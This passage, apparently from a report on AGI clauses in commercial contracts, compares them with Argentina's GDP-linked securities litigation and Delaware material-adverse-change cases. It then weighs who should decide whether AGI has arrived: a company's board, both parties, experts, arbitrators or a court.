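Workers' share of income appears to have changed more. Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDI) in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 was on track to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929. A trigger set at 50 percent would have been met, at least for that quarter. But the margin is small enough that a revision could reverse the result, and AI could have caused the fall without replacing anyone. GDI includes depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose each year. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, so a data center boom can reduce workers' share of GDI even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

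Unemployment is a poor sign of AGI for the opposite reason. AI could take over a great deal of work without raising unemployment if workers moved to other jobs, accepted lower pay or stopped looking for work, since people who stop looking don't count as unemployed. According to 牛, US layoffs were historically low in late 2026. An ordinary recession also raises unemployment even when AI plays no part. The cause matters less for a law that pays extra benefits when unemployment is high, because people who have lost their jobs need help either way.

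### Argentina's GDP-linked securities

Investors and the Argentine government spent years in court over a trigger based on published growth figures. The dispute goes back to 2001, when Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of debt. When the government offered creditors new bonds in 2005, some of them thought its forecast of 3 percent long-term growth was too low. To make the offer more attractive, it added securities that would pay out if the economy did better than forecast. The government issued more of them on the same terms in 2010.

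The contract listed a GDP figure for each year from 2005 to 2034, in 1993 prices. Investors would be paid for a given year only if actual GDP was above the listed figure and had grown faster that year than the listed figures did. Total payments could not exceed 48 percent of the securities' face value. Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, published the actual GDP figures, and its Ministry of Economy calculated the payments.

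Argentina paid about $10 billion under these securities before the dispute over 2013. INDEC published growth figures in 1993 prices for the first three quarters of that year, and the ministry set aside money for a payment. In March 2014, INDEC switched to 2004 prices, new methods and a new list of goods and services. It never published full-year figures for 2013 on the old basis. On the new basis, the economy had grown by 2.93 percent, less than the 3.22 percent in the table, and the ministry announced that it owed nothing.

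Argentina had good reasons to update its base year. Statisticians recommend doing so every five to ten years, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had pressed Argentina to do it since 2011 because it believed the old figures overstated GDP. But the old and new series gave very different growth rates. Growth in 2008, for example, was 6.76 percent in the old series and 3.10 percent in the new one.

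The contract anticipated a new base year. It said to multiply the table's figure for "such Reference Year" by a fraction, with GDP in the new prices on top and GDP in 1993 prices underneath. Let *B* be the figure in the table, *N* actual GDP in the new prices and *O* actual GDP in the old ones. The investors said that Argentina had to recalculate the fraction every year, which made the first condition:

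N > B × (N / O)

Dividing both sides by *N* and rearranging gives O > B, so the new series drops out. It also drops out of the growth condition. On this reading, the 1993 series would govern the payments until the securities expired.

Argentina said it had to calculate the fraction only once, using 2012, the last year with full figures in both series. Every figure in the table would then rise by the same proportion, so the growth target for 2013 would stay at 3.22 percent. Guillermo Nielsen, the former finance secretary who had led the 2005 restructuring, publicly disagreed and calculated an adjusted target of about 1.38 percent, which the economy had easily beaten. His figure implies growth of about 4.8 percent in the old series.

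Four investment funds sued in London in 2019 and won in the High Court in April 2023. In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the judge, Picken (2023), accepted the investors' reading and therefore declined to decide whether Argentina had produced its figures in bad faith. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in June 2024. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, Popplewell (2024) relied mainly on the clause's wording, which never mentioned 2012 or any other year for a one-time adjustment and always put 1993 prices in the denominator.

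Argentina objected that nobody would want to tie payments to the economy of 1993 for thirty years. Its expert showed that the investors' formula could require a payment during a recession. But the example needed a gap of 13.3 percentage points between growth in the two series, almost four times the largest gap in the tables for any year since 1950. Popplewell accepted that Argentina's version might be better in several respects, but the parties had chosen the other one and a court could not rewrite it.

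The ruling required Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest. Argentina had to deposit nearly €310 million with the court before it could appeal, according to Stabroek News (2024). The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case*), almost ten years after the payment was due.

Investors suing in New York have had less success. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed hedge funds' $650 million claim over similar securities, according to Argentina's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell. The funds lost because they had not met the contract's conditions for suing, and they filed again in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hedge Funds Revive Dispute Over Argentina GDP-Linked Securities* (2026). The judge had already let the securities' trustee proceed with a separate claim for at least $5 billion,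 Bloomberg Law reported in *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025).

### When one party calculates the figure

The London case is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a numerical trigger. The formula was unusual and had some odd consequences, but it was definite enough for the court to order a government to pay. A judge applying the phrase "most economically valuable work" would have no such formula to use.

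The Argentine case also shows that a party can influence a trigger without falsifying anything. Popplewell pointed out that INDEC could have waited a year before switching to 2004 prices. Argentina would then have owed a payment for 2013 even on its own reading of the contract. English law implies a duty not to make such choices irrationally or for an improper purpose, but Popplewell thought this duty would still allow Argentina to choose between two reasonable dates partly because one saved money.

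An AI company that calculates its own profit has the same freedom. It might honestly conclude that its chips will last six years instead of three, and choose to announce this in a year when it affects a trigger. A promise to act in good faith would probably not prevent that. The contract could instead require the company to keep calculating profit by the method it used when the parties signed, even if it adopts another for its public accounts. The court took a similar approach in the Argentina case. Both sides accepted that the government had an unwritten duty to publish whatever figures the formula needed, which turned out to be GDP in 1993 prices. Experts at the trial agreed that no statistics office had ever kept an old series going like this, but the court found that doing so would not be unduly difficult or expensive.

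An old method becomes less accurate over time, as a fixed list of jobs does. Because the investors won, their payments are tied to figures that the IMF had criticized as too high. But an outdated method that both sides accepted may still be better than an accurate one that either side can change alone.

Revisions are simpler to handle. In a 2004 paper that Popplewell discusses, the economists Eduardo Borensztein and Paolo Mauro recommended basing each payment on the GDP estimate available on a fixed date and ignoring later changes. A contract that used BEA's second estimate, for instance, would treat US growth in the third quarter of 2026 as 4.3 percent even if BEA later revised the figure. BEA also has no stake in a contract between two AI companies, which makes its figures safer to rely on than either company's accounts. That advantage disappears if the government has to pay when the trigger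 is met, as Argentina did.

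## What material adverse change cases show about vague thresholds

Buying a company usually takes months because regulators and shareholders have to approve the deal. If the business collapses in the meantime, the buyer may be able to withdraw under a material adverse change (MAC) clause, also called a material adverse effect clause. Every merger contract has one, as Hwang (2022) points out in *Collaborative Intent*, and negotiators argue over it at length but still leave it vague. Judges have interpreted these clauses in disputes worth billions of dollars, and their decisions are probably the best guide to how a court would treat a vague AGI trigger.

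### How the clause works

In April 2017 the German drug company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018), the Delaware judge's decision in their dispute, quotes the relevant clause of the contract in full. Fresenius could refuse to complete the purchase if anything happened that had "a material adverse effect" on Akorn's business, results or financial condition. Laster noted that this definition repeats the term it is meant to define.

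The agreement excluded many risks, so Fresenius could not withdraw because of a recession, a change in the law, a war, a pandemic or trouble across the whole drug industry. A fall in Akorn's share price or a missed forecast was not grounds for withdrawal either, although its cause might be.

Some of these exclusions have an exception for disproportionate harm. Suppose a recession cuts profits by 20 percent across the industry but by 70 percent at Akorn. Fresenius has to accept the first 20 percentage points, but it can use the other 50 as evidence of a material adverse change. Fresenius therefore bears the risks that neither company controls, and Akorn bears the risks of its own business, which it understands better and can do more to prevent.

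### How bad, and for how long

The leading case is *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (Strine, 2001). On January 1, 2001, Tyson Foods, the largest American chicken distributor, agreed to buy IBP, the largest beef distributor, for $30 a share. A severe winter then hurt both companies. IBP's first-quarter operating earnings were 64 percent lower than a year earlier, and it took a $60.4 million charge on a subsidiary where it had discovered accounting fraud. Tyson tried to withdraw, but Strine, the judge, ordered it to complete the purchase.

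Strine reasoned that because Tyson was buying IBP as part of a long-term strategy, a reasonable buyer in its position would care about IBP's earning power over a period "measured in years rather than months". One bad quarter might matter a great deal to a speculator, but not to that kind of buyer. If the first quarter's pace had continued, IBP would have earned about $200 million a year, roughly half its five-year average, and Strine thought that would have mattered to a reasonable buyer. But IBP's earnings had always risen and fallen with the supply of cattle, and they began to recover in the spring. Tyson offered no expert evidence that the bad quarter had reduced IBP's long-term value.

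The decision was close, and Strine called himself "confessedly torn". The law firm Katten explains that the outcome depended on the standard of proof. New York law governed the contract, so IBP only had to show that its case was more likely true than not. Delaware law requires clear and convincing evidence before a judge orders a company to complete a purchase, and IBP would have lost under that standard.

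In 2008 another Delaware judge rejected chemical company Hexion's attempt to get out of buying its competitor Huntsman. According to Laster, Huntsman's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) had fallen by 3 percent in 2007. Huntsman's managers expected a further fall of 7 percent in 2008, and Hexion expected 11 percent. Huntsman had done much worse than most similar companies, but the judge didn't need to consider that, because the exclusions and the exception for disproportionate harm only matter once the decline is material.

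No Delaware court let a buyer out under a MAC clause until *Akorn* in 2018. Akorn's results collapsed almost as soon as the companies signed:

| Change from a year earlier | Q2 2017 | Q3 2017 | Q4 2017 | Q1 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −29% | −29% | −34% | −27% |
| Operating income | −84% | −89% | −292% | −134% |
| Earnings per share | −96% | −105% | −300% | −170% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means a profit became a loss. Akorn had grown in each of the previous five years, and the causes of its decline looked permanent. New competitors had entered the market for its three top products, and it had lost an important contract. When Fresenius withdrew in April 2018, analysts' forecasts of Akorn's 2020 EBITDA were 66.9 percent lower than when the companies signed, while forecasts for similar companies had fallen by 15 percent.

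Laster did not set a percentage for future cases. Most courts that had considered a fall in profits of 40 percent or more had found a material adverse change, and an earlier Delaware judge had thought that 50 percent over two consecutive quarters would probably be enough. But a smaller fall could sometimes be enough, and a larger one could be insufficient, as IBP's was.

Fresenius also won on two other grounds, as Bookout and Micheletti (2018) explain in *Analyzing Akorn*. Akorn had broken its promises about how it would run the business before the sale and had given false assurances about its compliance with drug regulations. According to LexBlog, the compliance problems cost about $900 million, only about a fifth of the $4.75 billion purchase price, but Laster considered that material too.

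Buyers still rarely win. In April 2021 a Delaware judge ordered a private equity firm to complete its purchase of a cake decoration company after the firm tried to back out because of Covid (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2021). The company's sales had dropped sharply but then started to recover. In July 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court left a finding of a material adverse effect in place in a fraud case, *Paragon Metals v. Smith*. But that is weak support for future buyers because the chief executive being sued had not challenged the finding on appeal, as Jenkins (2026) notes in *M&A Fraud*.

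Judges sometimes have to predict whether harm will occur at all. In 2017 Boston Scientific agreed to buy Channel Medsystems, whose only product, a device for treating heavy menstrual bleeding, still needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Channel then discovered that one of its managers had falsified records, some of which it had already sent to the FDA. Boston Scientific withdrew, but the FDA accepted Channel's plan to fix the problem and approved the device in March 2019, before the contract's deadline. That December the Delaware court ordered Boston Scientific to complete the purchase. By then the judge knew how the FDA had responded to the fraud, but in a dispute over AGI no agency would have made a comparable decision.

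### Who bears which risk

Akorn blamed its losses on falling prices throughout the generic drug industry, which did not count as a material adverse change under the merger agreement. Laster disagreed because the new competitors and the lost contract were problems specific to Akorn. Even if the whole industry had shared them, Akorn had done worse than every comparable company on almost every measure.

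Akorn also argued that Fresenius knew about these risks when it signed. Laster held that this didn't matter because the contract listed the risks that Fresenius accepted, and known risks weren't on the list. English law gives more weight to what the parties knew. In *Grupo Hotelero Urvasco v. Carey Value Added* (2013), a dispute over a hotel loan, the High Court held that a lender can't invoke a MAC clause on the basis of circumstances it knew about when it made the loan, unless they later become materially worse.

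The list of exclusions can matter more than the size of the loss. In September 2019 MAPS, part of a Korean financial group, agreed to pay AB Stable $5.8 billion for 15 American luxury hotels. The Covid pandemic then emptied them. The contract's material adverse change clause excluded losses from "natural disasters or calamities" but did not mention pandemics. In *AB Stable v. MAPS* (2020), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the pandemic was a calamity, so MAPS could not use the clause however much the hotels had lost. The court still let MAPS out of the deal, because AB Stable had closed two hotels and cut back others, breaking its promise to keep running the business as it had in the past.

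### A clause with a number in it

An Australian case shows that a numerical threshold doesn't always prevent a dispute. In February 2025 the American drug company Cosette agreed to buy Mayne Pharma for A$7.40 a share, according to the Takeovers Panel's *Reasons for decision*. The law firm Russell McVeagh explains that Cosette could withdraw if an event was reasonably expected to cut Mayne's "Maintainable EBITDA" by at least A$10.76 million over 12 months. Mayne then had a weak quarter and received a letter from the FDA about how it promoted one of its main products. Cosette said these problems met the threshold.

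The Supreme Court of New South Wales ruled against Cosette in October 2025. Capital Brief reported that the judge accepted parts of the weak quarter as an adverse change but found that their effect was less than A$10.76 million. Mayne had also lowered its forecasts, but HWL Ebsworth, another law firm, explains that the judge saw these only as estimates made at a particular time, not as a change in the company's finances. Mallesons similarly concludes that a missed forecast is evidence of an adverse change, but that buyers in future deals will still have to show what caused the change and how much harm it did.

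Gilbert + Tobin, which represented Mayne, concludes that a material adverse change is hard for buyers to prove even when the contract gives a figure. The firm has an interest in that reading, but the result supports it. Although the contract specified how large the fall in earnings had to be, the two companies could still argue about which earnings were "maintainable" and how much of the decline would last.

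### An AGI declaration after one good quarter

Suppose a contract gives a cloud company access to an AI developer's models until the developer's AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The contract names no one to decide when that happens. In one quarter, the developer's score on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, rises from 41 to 58 percent. The developer announces that it has reached AGI and cuts off access, and the cloud company sues in Delaware.

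The developer would probably have to prove that AGI had arrived, because it wants to be excused from a promise. The ordinary civil standard would apply. But the cloud company would need clear and convincing evidence to get an order restoring its access. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the developer would have broken the contract, but the cloud company might receive only damages, which would be hard to calculate. Amazon's $35 billion commitment, also under Delaware law, would have put OpenAI in a similar position if the secret event was AGI, because OpenAI would probably have needed clear and convincing evidence to make Amazon buy the shares.

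One good quarter would be weak evidence by the standard in *IBP*. The developer could argue that a capability, unlike earnings that fall in a bad winter, is permanent once achieved. But the score could overstate what the model can do, for example if some test projects had leaked into the training data. A judge would probably want similar results on new projects and other tests, and perhaps in paid work. Akorn's decline had lasted a full year by the time of the trial. If the developer had to wait that long, it would have to keep sharing models it sincerely believed were AGI.

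The judge would also have to decide what a score of 58 percent means. "Most" is more definite than "material", since it at least implies more than half. But the companies in *Akorn* argued about ordinary financial measures like revenue and earnings, whereas these two would disagree about whether freelance projects represent the economy at all. Under the reasoning in the Mayne case, the score is only evidence that AI outperforms people. The developer would have to connect the score to the rest of the work people do and show that the gain came from the AI, not from a larger budget or human help.

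The cloud company might object that everyone who signed the contract expected AI to improve. That argument would probably fail in Delaware, because an AGI clause exists to deal with expected progress. A list of exclusions would help the cloud company more, such as gains that depend on human correction or on spending more than a person would charge. None of the published AGI terms includes such a list.

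The developer could also lose its rights by waiting too long. The Australian judge held that Cosette had given up its right to withdraw by amending the contract and taking further steps to complete the purchase. A developer that believed it had reached AGI but kept signing amendments and accepting payments might face the same objection. Its other conduct could matter too. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Invalidates Buyer Termination And Orders Specific Performance* (2026) describes a buyer that could not use a missed antitrust deadline to leave a $2.35 billion deal.

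### Why companies might want a vague clause

Merger lawyers could replace "material" with a specified fall in profits or share price, but they rarely do. Albert Choi and George Triantis argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that vague clauses can work better because they are expensive to litigate. A company that knows its case is weak may decide a lawsuit isn't worth the cost.

In a simplified version of their example, a buyer agrees to pay $100 million for a company. Before the sale, the seller can spend $40 million to protect the business, perhaps by keeping important customers happy. If the seller doesn't, the company will be worth only $50 million to the buyer and $40 million to the seller. Spending the $40 million is worthwhile because it saves the buyer $50 million.

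First suppose the buyer can withdraw if the company's share price falls below a set level. Anyone can check the price for free, but it reflects the true state of the business only 75 percent of the time. If the seller neglects the business, there is a 25 percent chance that the share price stays high and the buyer has to pay the full $100 million. Otherwise, the two sides renegotiate and the seller gets $50 million. Neglect therefore earns the seller an average of:

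0.25 × $100 million + 0.75 × $50 million = $62.5 million

If the seller protects the business, it keeps only $60 million after paying for the protection. So it chooses neglect.

Now suppose the contract has a vague MAC clause instead. A lawsuit costs each side $25 million, and the court gets the answer right only 60 percent of the time. If a seller that neglected the business sues, it has a 40 percent chance of selling for $100 million a company that it values at $40 million. Its expected gain is:

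0.4 × $60 million − $25 million = −$1 million

The seller doesn't sue, and the buyer knows it won't. The table shows what the seller ends up with in each case.

| Type of clause | Seller protects the business | Seller neglects the business |
|---|---|---|
| Share price threshold | $60 million | $62.5 million |
| Vague MAC clause | $60 million | $50 million |

The vague clause gives the seller a reason to protect the business even though the court is less accurate than the share price.

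This only works if legal costs are neither too low nor too high. In another of Choi and Triantis's examples, winning is worth $60 million to the seller. With a court that is right 60 percent of the time, a strong claim is worth $36 million on average and a weak one $24 million. If the lawsuit costs less than $24 million, sellers with weak claims will sue too. If it costs more than $36 million, even sellers with strong claims won't sue. The parties can adjust these incentives, for instance by making the loser pay both sides' costs or by replacing the full loss with a fixed fee.

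Legal costs would almost certainly be too low to discourage weak claims under an AGI clause. If $10 billion were at stake and the court were just as accurate, a lawsuit would have to cost more than $4 billion to discourage them. Even if the court were right 90 percent of the time, the lawsuit would have to cost more than $1 billion. The stakes may already be too high for legal costs to discourage weak claims in large mergers. Akorn sued despite its terrible results. By the time of the trial, analysts valued it at $5 to $12 a share without the merger, so it stood to gain at least $22 a share, or well over $2 billion. The case involved 1,892 exhibits, 54 depositions and a five-day trial, but surely cost far less than a billion dollars. Damage to a company's reputation and the distraction of its managers add to the cost, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

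The argument also assumes that the company deciding whether to sue knows the truth. In a merger, that company is usually the seller, which knows its own business best. Under the imagined AGI contract, the developer knows the most about its models, but it can cut off access and leave the less informed cloud company to sue. The Amazon agreement was better designed in this respect. If Amazon had refused to pay, OpenAI would have had to sue and present its evidence. Even then, OpenAI might not have known whether it had a strong case, because inside information can establish facts, such as a seller's loss of its best customers, but not the meaning of an undefined term.

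Vagueness may also have simpler causes. Hwang interviewed two dozen people who negotiate deals for their companies and found that many departments have to approve a contract before anyone signs it. The wording may be a compromise between departments rather than a deliberate strategy. Another explanation, which Choi and Triantis attribute to the law professor Steven Davidoff, is that a vague clause gives both sides something to bargain with if the deal goes badly. This fits what is publicly known about OpenAI and Microsoft, which renegotiated their AGI clause several times and never asked a court to interpret it. The clause may have been more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a test of whether AGI had arrived.

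### How far the comparison goes

Judges in MAC cases have evidence that a judge in an AGI case would lack. They can start with a company's accounts, which follow standard rules and are usually audited, and compare them with the company's past results. IBP's bad quarter looked less alarming because its earnings had been uneven for five years, while Akorn's decline looked worse because it followed five years of growth. An AGI trigger compares AI with people, and nobody keeps standard records of how well people do most kinds of work.

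MAC clauses also cover a short period. Fresenius withdrew from the Akorn deal two days before the first anniversary of signing, which was the contract's original deadline. The generic drug business was still recognizably the same. By contrast, Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI was supposed to last until 2030, long enough for AI and human jobs to change beyond what either company had in mind when it signed.

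The third advantage is precedent. Merger contracts resemble one another, so a ruling on one clause helps lawyers interpret others. Only a few AGI clauses are publicly known, their wording differs, and no court has ruled on any of them.

But judges once had little guidance on "material" either. When Strine decided *IBP*, the few New York cases on the subject were inconsistent, and the contract didn't say how large or lasting a decline had to be. Strine worked out an answer from the reasons companies buy other companies. A judge could approach an AGI clause the same way. If the clause was meant to keep a commercial partner from controlling a technology that could replace most workers, a high score on a set of freelance projects would not be enough to trigger it, but evidence that companies could hand whole departments over to the AI might be.

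The material adverse change cases are a good answer to the claim that a court could do nothing with an AGI clause, but they are less reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on one. Seventeen years passed between *IBP* and the first Delaware decision in a buyer's favor, and the meaning of "material" became clearer only because companies kept bringing new cases. AI companies might settle or rewrite their contracts long before courts had decided enough cases to establish what "most economically valuable work" means.

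The first judge to hear an AGI case would probably require a strong showing from the party that says the trigger has been met, as Strine did when faced with uncertainty in *IBP*. That would make a vague AGI clause hard to invoke, which would help a company that loses rights or has to pay when AGI arrives. A developer that wants a better chance of invoking the clause can ask for a contract that leaves the decision to someone other than a judge, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it gave that power to its own board.

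## Who decides whether AGI has arrived

The 2019 contract left the decision to OpenAI's board, but it could instead have required Microsoft to agree, or given the decision to a panel of experts, arbitrators or a court. The choice affects how much evidence the decider sees and whether anyone can correct a mistake. It can also change the answer, because some deciders can interpret the word "AGI" while others can only find facts.

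### One company's board

A board can act quickly and already has the evidence, including test results for unreleased models, but it has an interest in the answer. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, the company could have stopped sharing new technology with Microsoft. But while OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, the board also had a reason to delay declaring AGI, however capable the models were.

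Courts limit a board's power to decide whether AGI has arrived, even if the contract doesn't. Delaware judges read a duty of good faith into every contract, and a company breaches it by using its discretion arbitrarily to deny the other side the benefit of the deal. In *Jason Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (Traynor, 2023), the Delaware Supreme Court cites an older ruling that applies this duty to a party that decides whether a condition has occurred, as a board does under an AGI clause.

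Good faith is a modest requirement. If a careful internal study finds that a company's AI beats people at work accounting for 55 percent of wages, and the board then declares AGI, the board has probably acted in good faith even if the study turns out to be wrong. If the company's scientists had put the figure at 30 percent and the board declared AGI a week before a large payment was due, a judge would probably find bad faith. But the other company would have to sue to obtain the study.

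Courts give a board less freedom when it interprets a contract. Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug company Kiromic, held options on about a million shares, and Kiromic claimed that a later agreement had canceled them. That agreement sent disputes about its meaning to a committee of Kiromic's own board, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee ruled for the company without giving reasons. Kiromic's lawyer told the Delaware Supreme Court that judges would have to accept the committee's reading even if it contradicted clear Delaware law. Justice Traynor rejected that argument and held that a judge must interpret the agreement afresh.

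A judge might similarly accept the OpenAI board's findings about how well the company's AI performs, but not the board's reading of "most economically valuable work". The board's decision would be safer from challenge if the contract made the board's good-faith determination that AGI has arrived the trigger, instead of AGI itself. A court would then mainly consider whether the board had made that determination honestly.

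### Both companies together

If both companies have to agree that AGI has arrived, neither can surprise the other. They can use any evidence they like and even change the definition, and a court would have little reason to disturb a decision they both signed. But neither can make the other share evidence unless the contract gives it that right, and the company that would lose from AGI can refuse. If Microsoft were receiving $5 billion a year until AGI, it would not give up that income unless OpenAI offered something of similar value. The companies would then be renegotiating, which they could have done without a trigger.

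The reported 2023 test weakened this veto by allowing Microsoft only reasonable objections, but that limit works only if someone other than Microsoft can decide what is reasonable.

### A court, and the lawsuit over GPT-4

A court has the strongest powers to get evidence, since it can order both companies to hand over documents and make outsiders testify under oath. The public knows how the 2019 contract defined AGI only because the contract became a trial exhibit. A judge can also interpret the definition and order a remedy, and an appeal court can correct legal mistakes. But a court may resolve a case without deciding the question about AGI, as happened when Elon Musk sued OpenAI.

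Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, filed the lawsuit in San Francisco at the end of February 2024. According to WIRED's report, *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for ‘Flagrant Breaches’ of Contract*, the complaint alleged that OpenAI was refining AGI to make money for Microsoft and that its model GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm". Musk asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. To support this, he cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of AGI.

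Musk would probably have lost on this point. An incomplete version of AGI is not AGI, and the researchers weren't applying the contract's definition. Musk also wasn't a party to the license, which left the decision to OpenAI's board. But no judge ruled on the request, because Musk withdrew the lawsuit in June 2024. He filed a new one in federal court a few months later, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts. In the new case, he argued that OpenAI's nonprofit could not legally become a corporation without violating its founding purpose (Fortune, 2024).

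The case went to trial in spring 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

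The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. On the verdict form, the jurors answered questions only about the time limits (The Decoder, 2026). Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that there had been no finding on the charitable trust. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. A successful appeal would probably revive only the claims that went to trial, and a court could decide those without ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

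Time limits for suing could also matter in a dispute between an AI company and its partner. If their rights depend on AGI's arrival rather than on a declaration that it has arrived, the period for suing may begin before either company says anything. A company that believes AGI has arrived but waits years for better evidence could lose its claim.

### Experts and arbitrators

The parties can keep most of the dispute out of court by appointing experts or arbitrators. An expert determination is a binding decision by a specialist on a defined question, such as the value of a building. Arbitration is closer to a private trial, in which the arbitrators usually decide both the facts and the law and can order a remedy.

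Delaware judges distinguish arbitrators from experts mainly by how much authority the contract gives the decider, and less by what the contract calls the process. In *Georgia Security Solutions, LLC v. NewCBN, LLC* (Laster, 2026), the buyer of a video monitoring business owed the seller up to $6 million more if revenue was high enough. The contract had an independent accountant settle disputes about the payment and deemed the accountant's decision "an arbitration award". The judge still treated the accountant as an expert. The contract did not provide for a hearing or arbitration rules, and the accountant's figure had to fall between the two sides' figures.

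An expert's authority is usually narrow, even when the sums are large. In 2015 Westinghouse agreed to buy a nuclear construction business from Chicago Bridge for a starting price of zero, to be adjusted later for changes in working capital. Westinghouse then claimed almost $2 billion, mostly arguing that the business had never kept its accounts properly. Under the contract, disputes about the adjustment went to an auditor acting "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". The auditor had 30 days to decide and could consider only written submissions.

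In *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Westinghouse Electric Company LLC* (Strine, 2017), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor could not hear Westinghouse's complaints about the old accounts. The contract barred claims for damages over those accounts once the sale had closed, and the companies could risk such a fast procedure only because the auditor's question was narrow. A judge might similarly doubt that two companies meant to settle a question worth tens of billions of dollars by giving an AGI panel a month to read written submissions.

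A contract may also limit the evidence that experts can see. When Informa bought the publisher Penton, the two sides disagreed about how to treat $40 million in tax deductions. The seller would get about $600,000 under Informa's method and roughly $16 million under its own. It wanted to show the accounting firm Ernst & Young documents from the negotiations, but *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (Laster, 2018) held that the firm couldn't consider them. The contract limited the firm to the agreement, one presentation from each side and one reply, and ruled out testimony and demands for documents. Under the same wording, an AGI panel could not require OpenAI to hand over its internal test results.

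If the contract allows it, though, experts can investigate for themselves. In 1910 the US Supreme Court upheld a valuation of Omaha's waterworks by appraisers who had examined the owner's books without the city's representatives present. That would have been misconduct in an arbitration, but the court expected engineers to use their own methods. AI experts could likewise design and run their own tests if the developer gave them access to the model.

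Arbitrators can demand more evidence. *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (Traynor, 2026) involved a game company that Stillfront bought for $90 million, plus up to $30 million depending on its earnings. The sellers' representative, Fortis, accused Stillfront of reducing those earnings in bad faith. The arbitrator, an accountant, made Stillfront produce more than 10,000 pages of documents, found too little evidence of bad faith and awarded the sellers nothing.

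The Stillfront contract closely resembled others that Delaware judges have read as calling for an expert rather than an arbitrator. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* suggests that the Supreme Court would have read this one the same way if Fortis's lawyer had not repeatedly called the process arbitration.

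### How far a court will review the decision

A judge will rarely overturn an expert's findings of fact unless there was fraud or bad faith. Some contracts also allow a challenge for "manifest error", but that exception is narrow. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) let an accountant's decision stand even though the accountant seemed to have confused two invoices, because the sellers would have received the maximum payment anyway. Judges don't defer in this way to an expert's interpretation of the contract and can replace it, as in *Terrell*.

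Arbitrators' decisions are much harder to overturn, even on questions of law. Traynor discusses an earlier case in which the media company Viacom complained that accountants acting as arbitrators had ignored a $200 million accounting entry. The court left their decision in place and said that ignoring the entry would not have been misconduct even if they were wrong to do so. Arbitration therefore offers the most final answer, but a mistaken ruling that AGI had arrived would probably be final too.

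The table compares the five deciders. A contract can change many of these details.

| Decider | What it may decide | Evidence it can compel | Court review | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's board | Whatever the contract leaves to it | Its own company's records | Good faith; a judge may reinterpret the contract | Decides in its own interest |
| Both companies | Anything, including a new definition | None, unless the contract gives a right to information | Very little once both have signed | One refuses to agree |
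| Expert panel | A defined technical question | Only what the contract provides | Narrow on facts, full on interpretation | Leaves the meaning of AGI to a court |
| Arbitrators | Facts, law and remedies | Documents and testimony from the parties, with less power over outsiders | Very narrow | A serious mistake stands |
| Court | Facts, law and remedies | Documents and testimony from parties and outsiders | Appeal, mainly on questions of law | Takes years, or decides the case on another ground |

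### Who gets to interpret "AGI"

Suppose experts find that AI beats people at work accounting for 53 percent of wages but only 46 percent of workers, as in the invented economy described earlier. They may have measured both figures perfectly and still not know whether "most economically valuable work" refers to wages or workers. Three possible clauses would give that question to different people:

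- *"The experts will determine whether AI outperforms people at work accounting for more than half of US wages in 2025."* The companies have already chosen wages, so the experts mainly have to find facts. A judge would probably accept their answer.
- *"The experts will determine whether the developer has achieved AGI."* The experts can measure performance, but either company can ask a judge to decide what AGI means.
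- *"The arbitrators will decide all questions of fact and law, including the meaning of AGI, under the rules of the American Arbitration Association."* The arbitrators choose between wages and workers, and a court would probably have to accept their choice even if it disagreed.

Experts have some room to interpret contract terms. In the *Georgia Security* case, Laster allowed the accountant to interpret terms closely tied to the revenue calculation, including those governing how accounting standards applied. But a court had to decide which months of revenue counted. Mondaq describes a case about subscription add-ons and "freemium" products in which another Delaware judge held that an accountant could not resolve a dispute over the definition of recurring revenue.

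An AI company could argue that AGI is a technical term, so AI experts should interpret it. That argument might work for a term like "autonomous" if the contract referred to an established test. It is less convincing for "most economically valuable work", because AI researchers have no agreed way to weigh a nurse's work against a programmer's. The choice between measuring work by wages and by number of workers seems closer to the choice of months, which the judge kept for the court.

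An expert's reading of the contract can still be useful. Traynor notes that if Kiromic's committee had sided with Terrell, the company would have found it hard to challenge its own committee in court. Neither company would have that difficulty with an independent panel, but a well-reasoned opinion from the panel might persuade them to settle.

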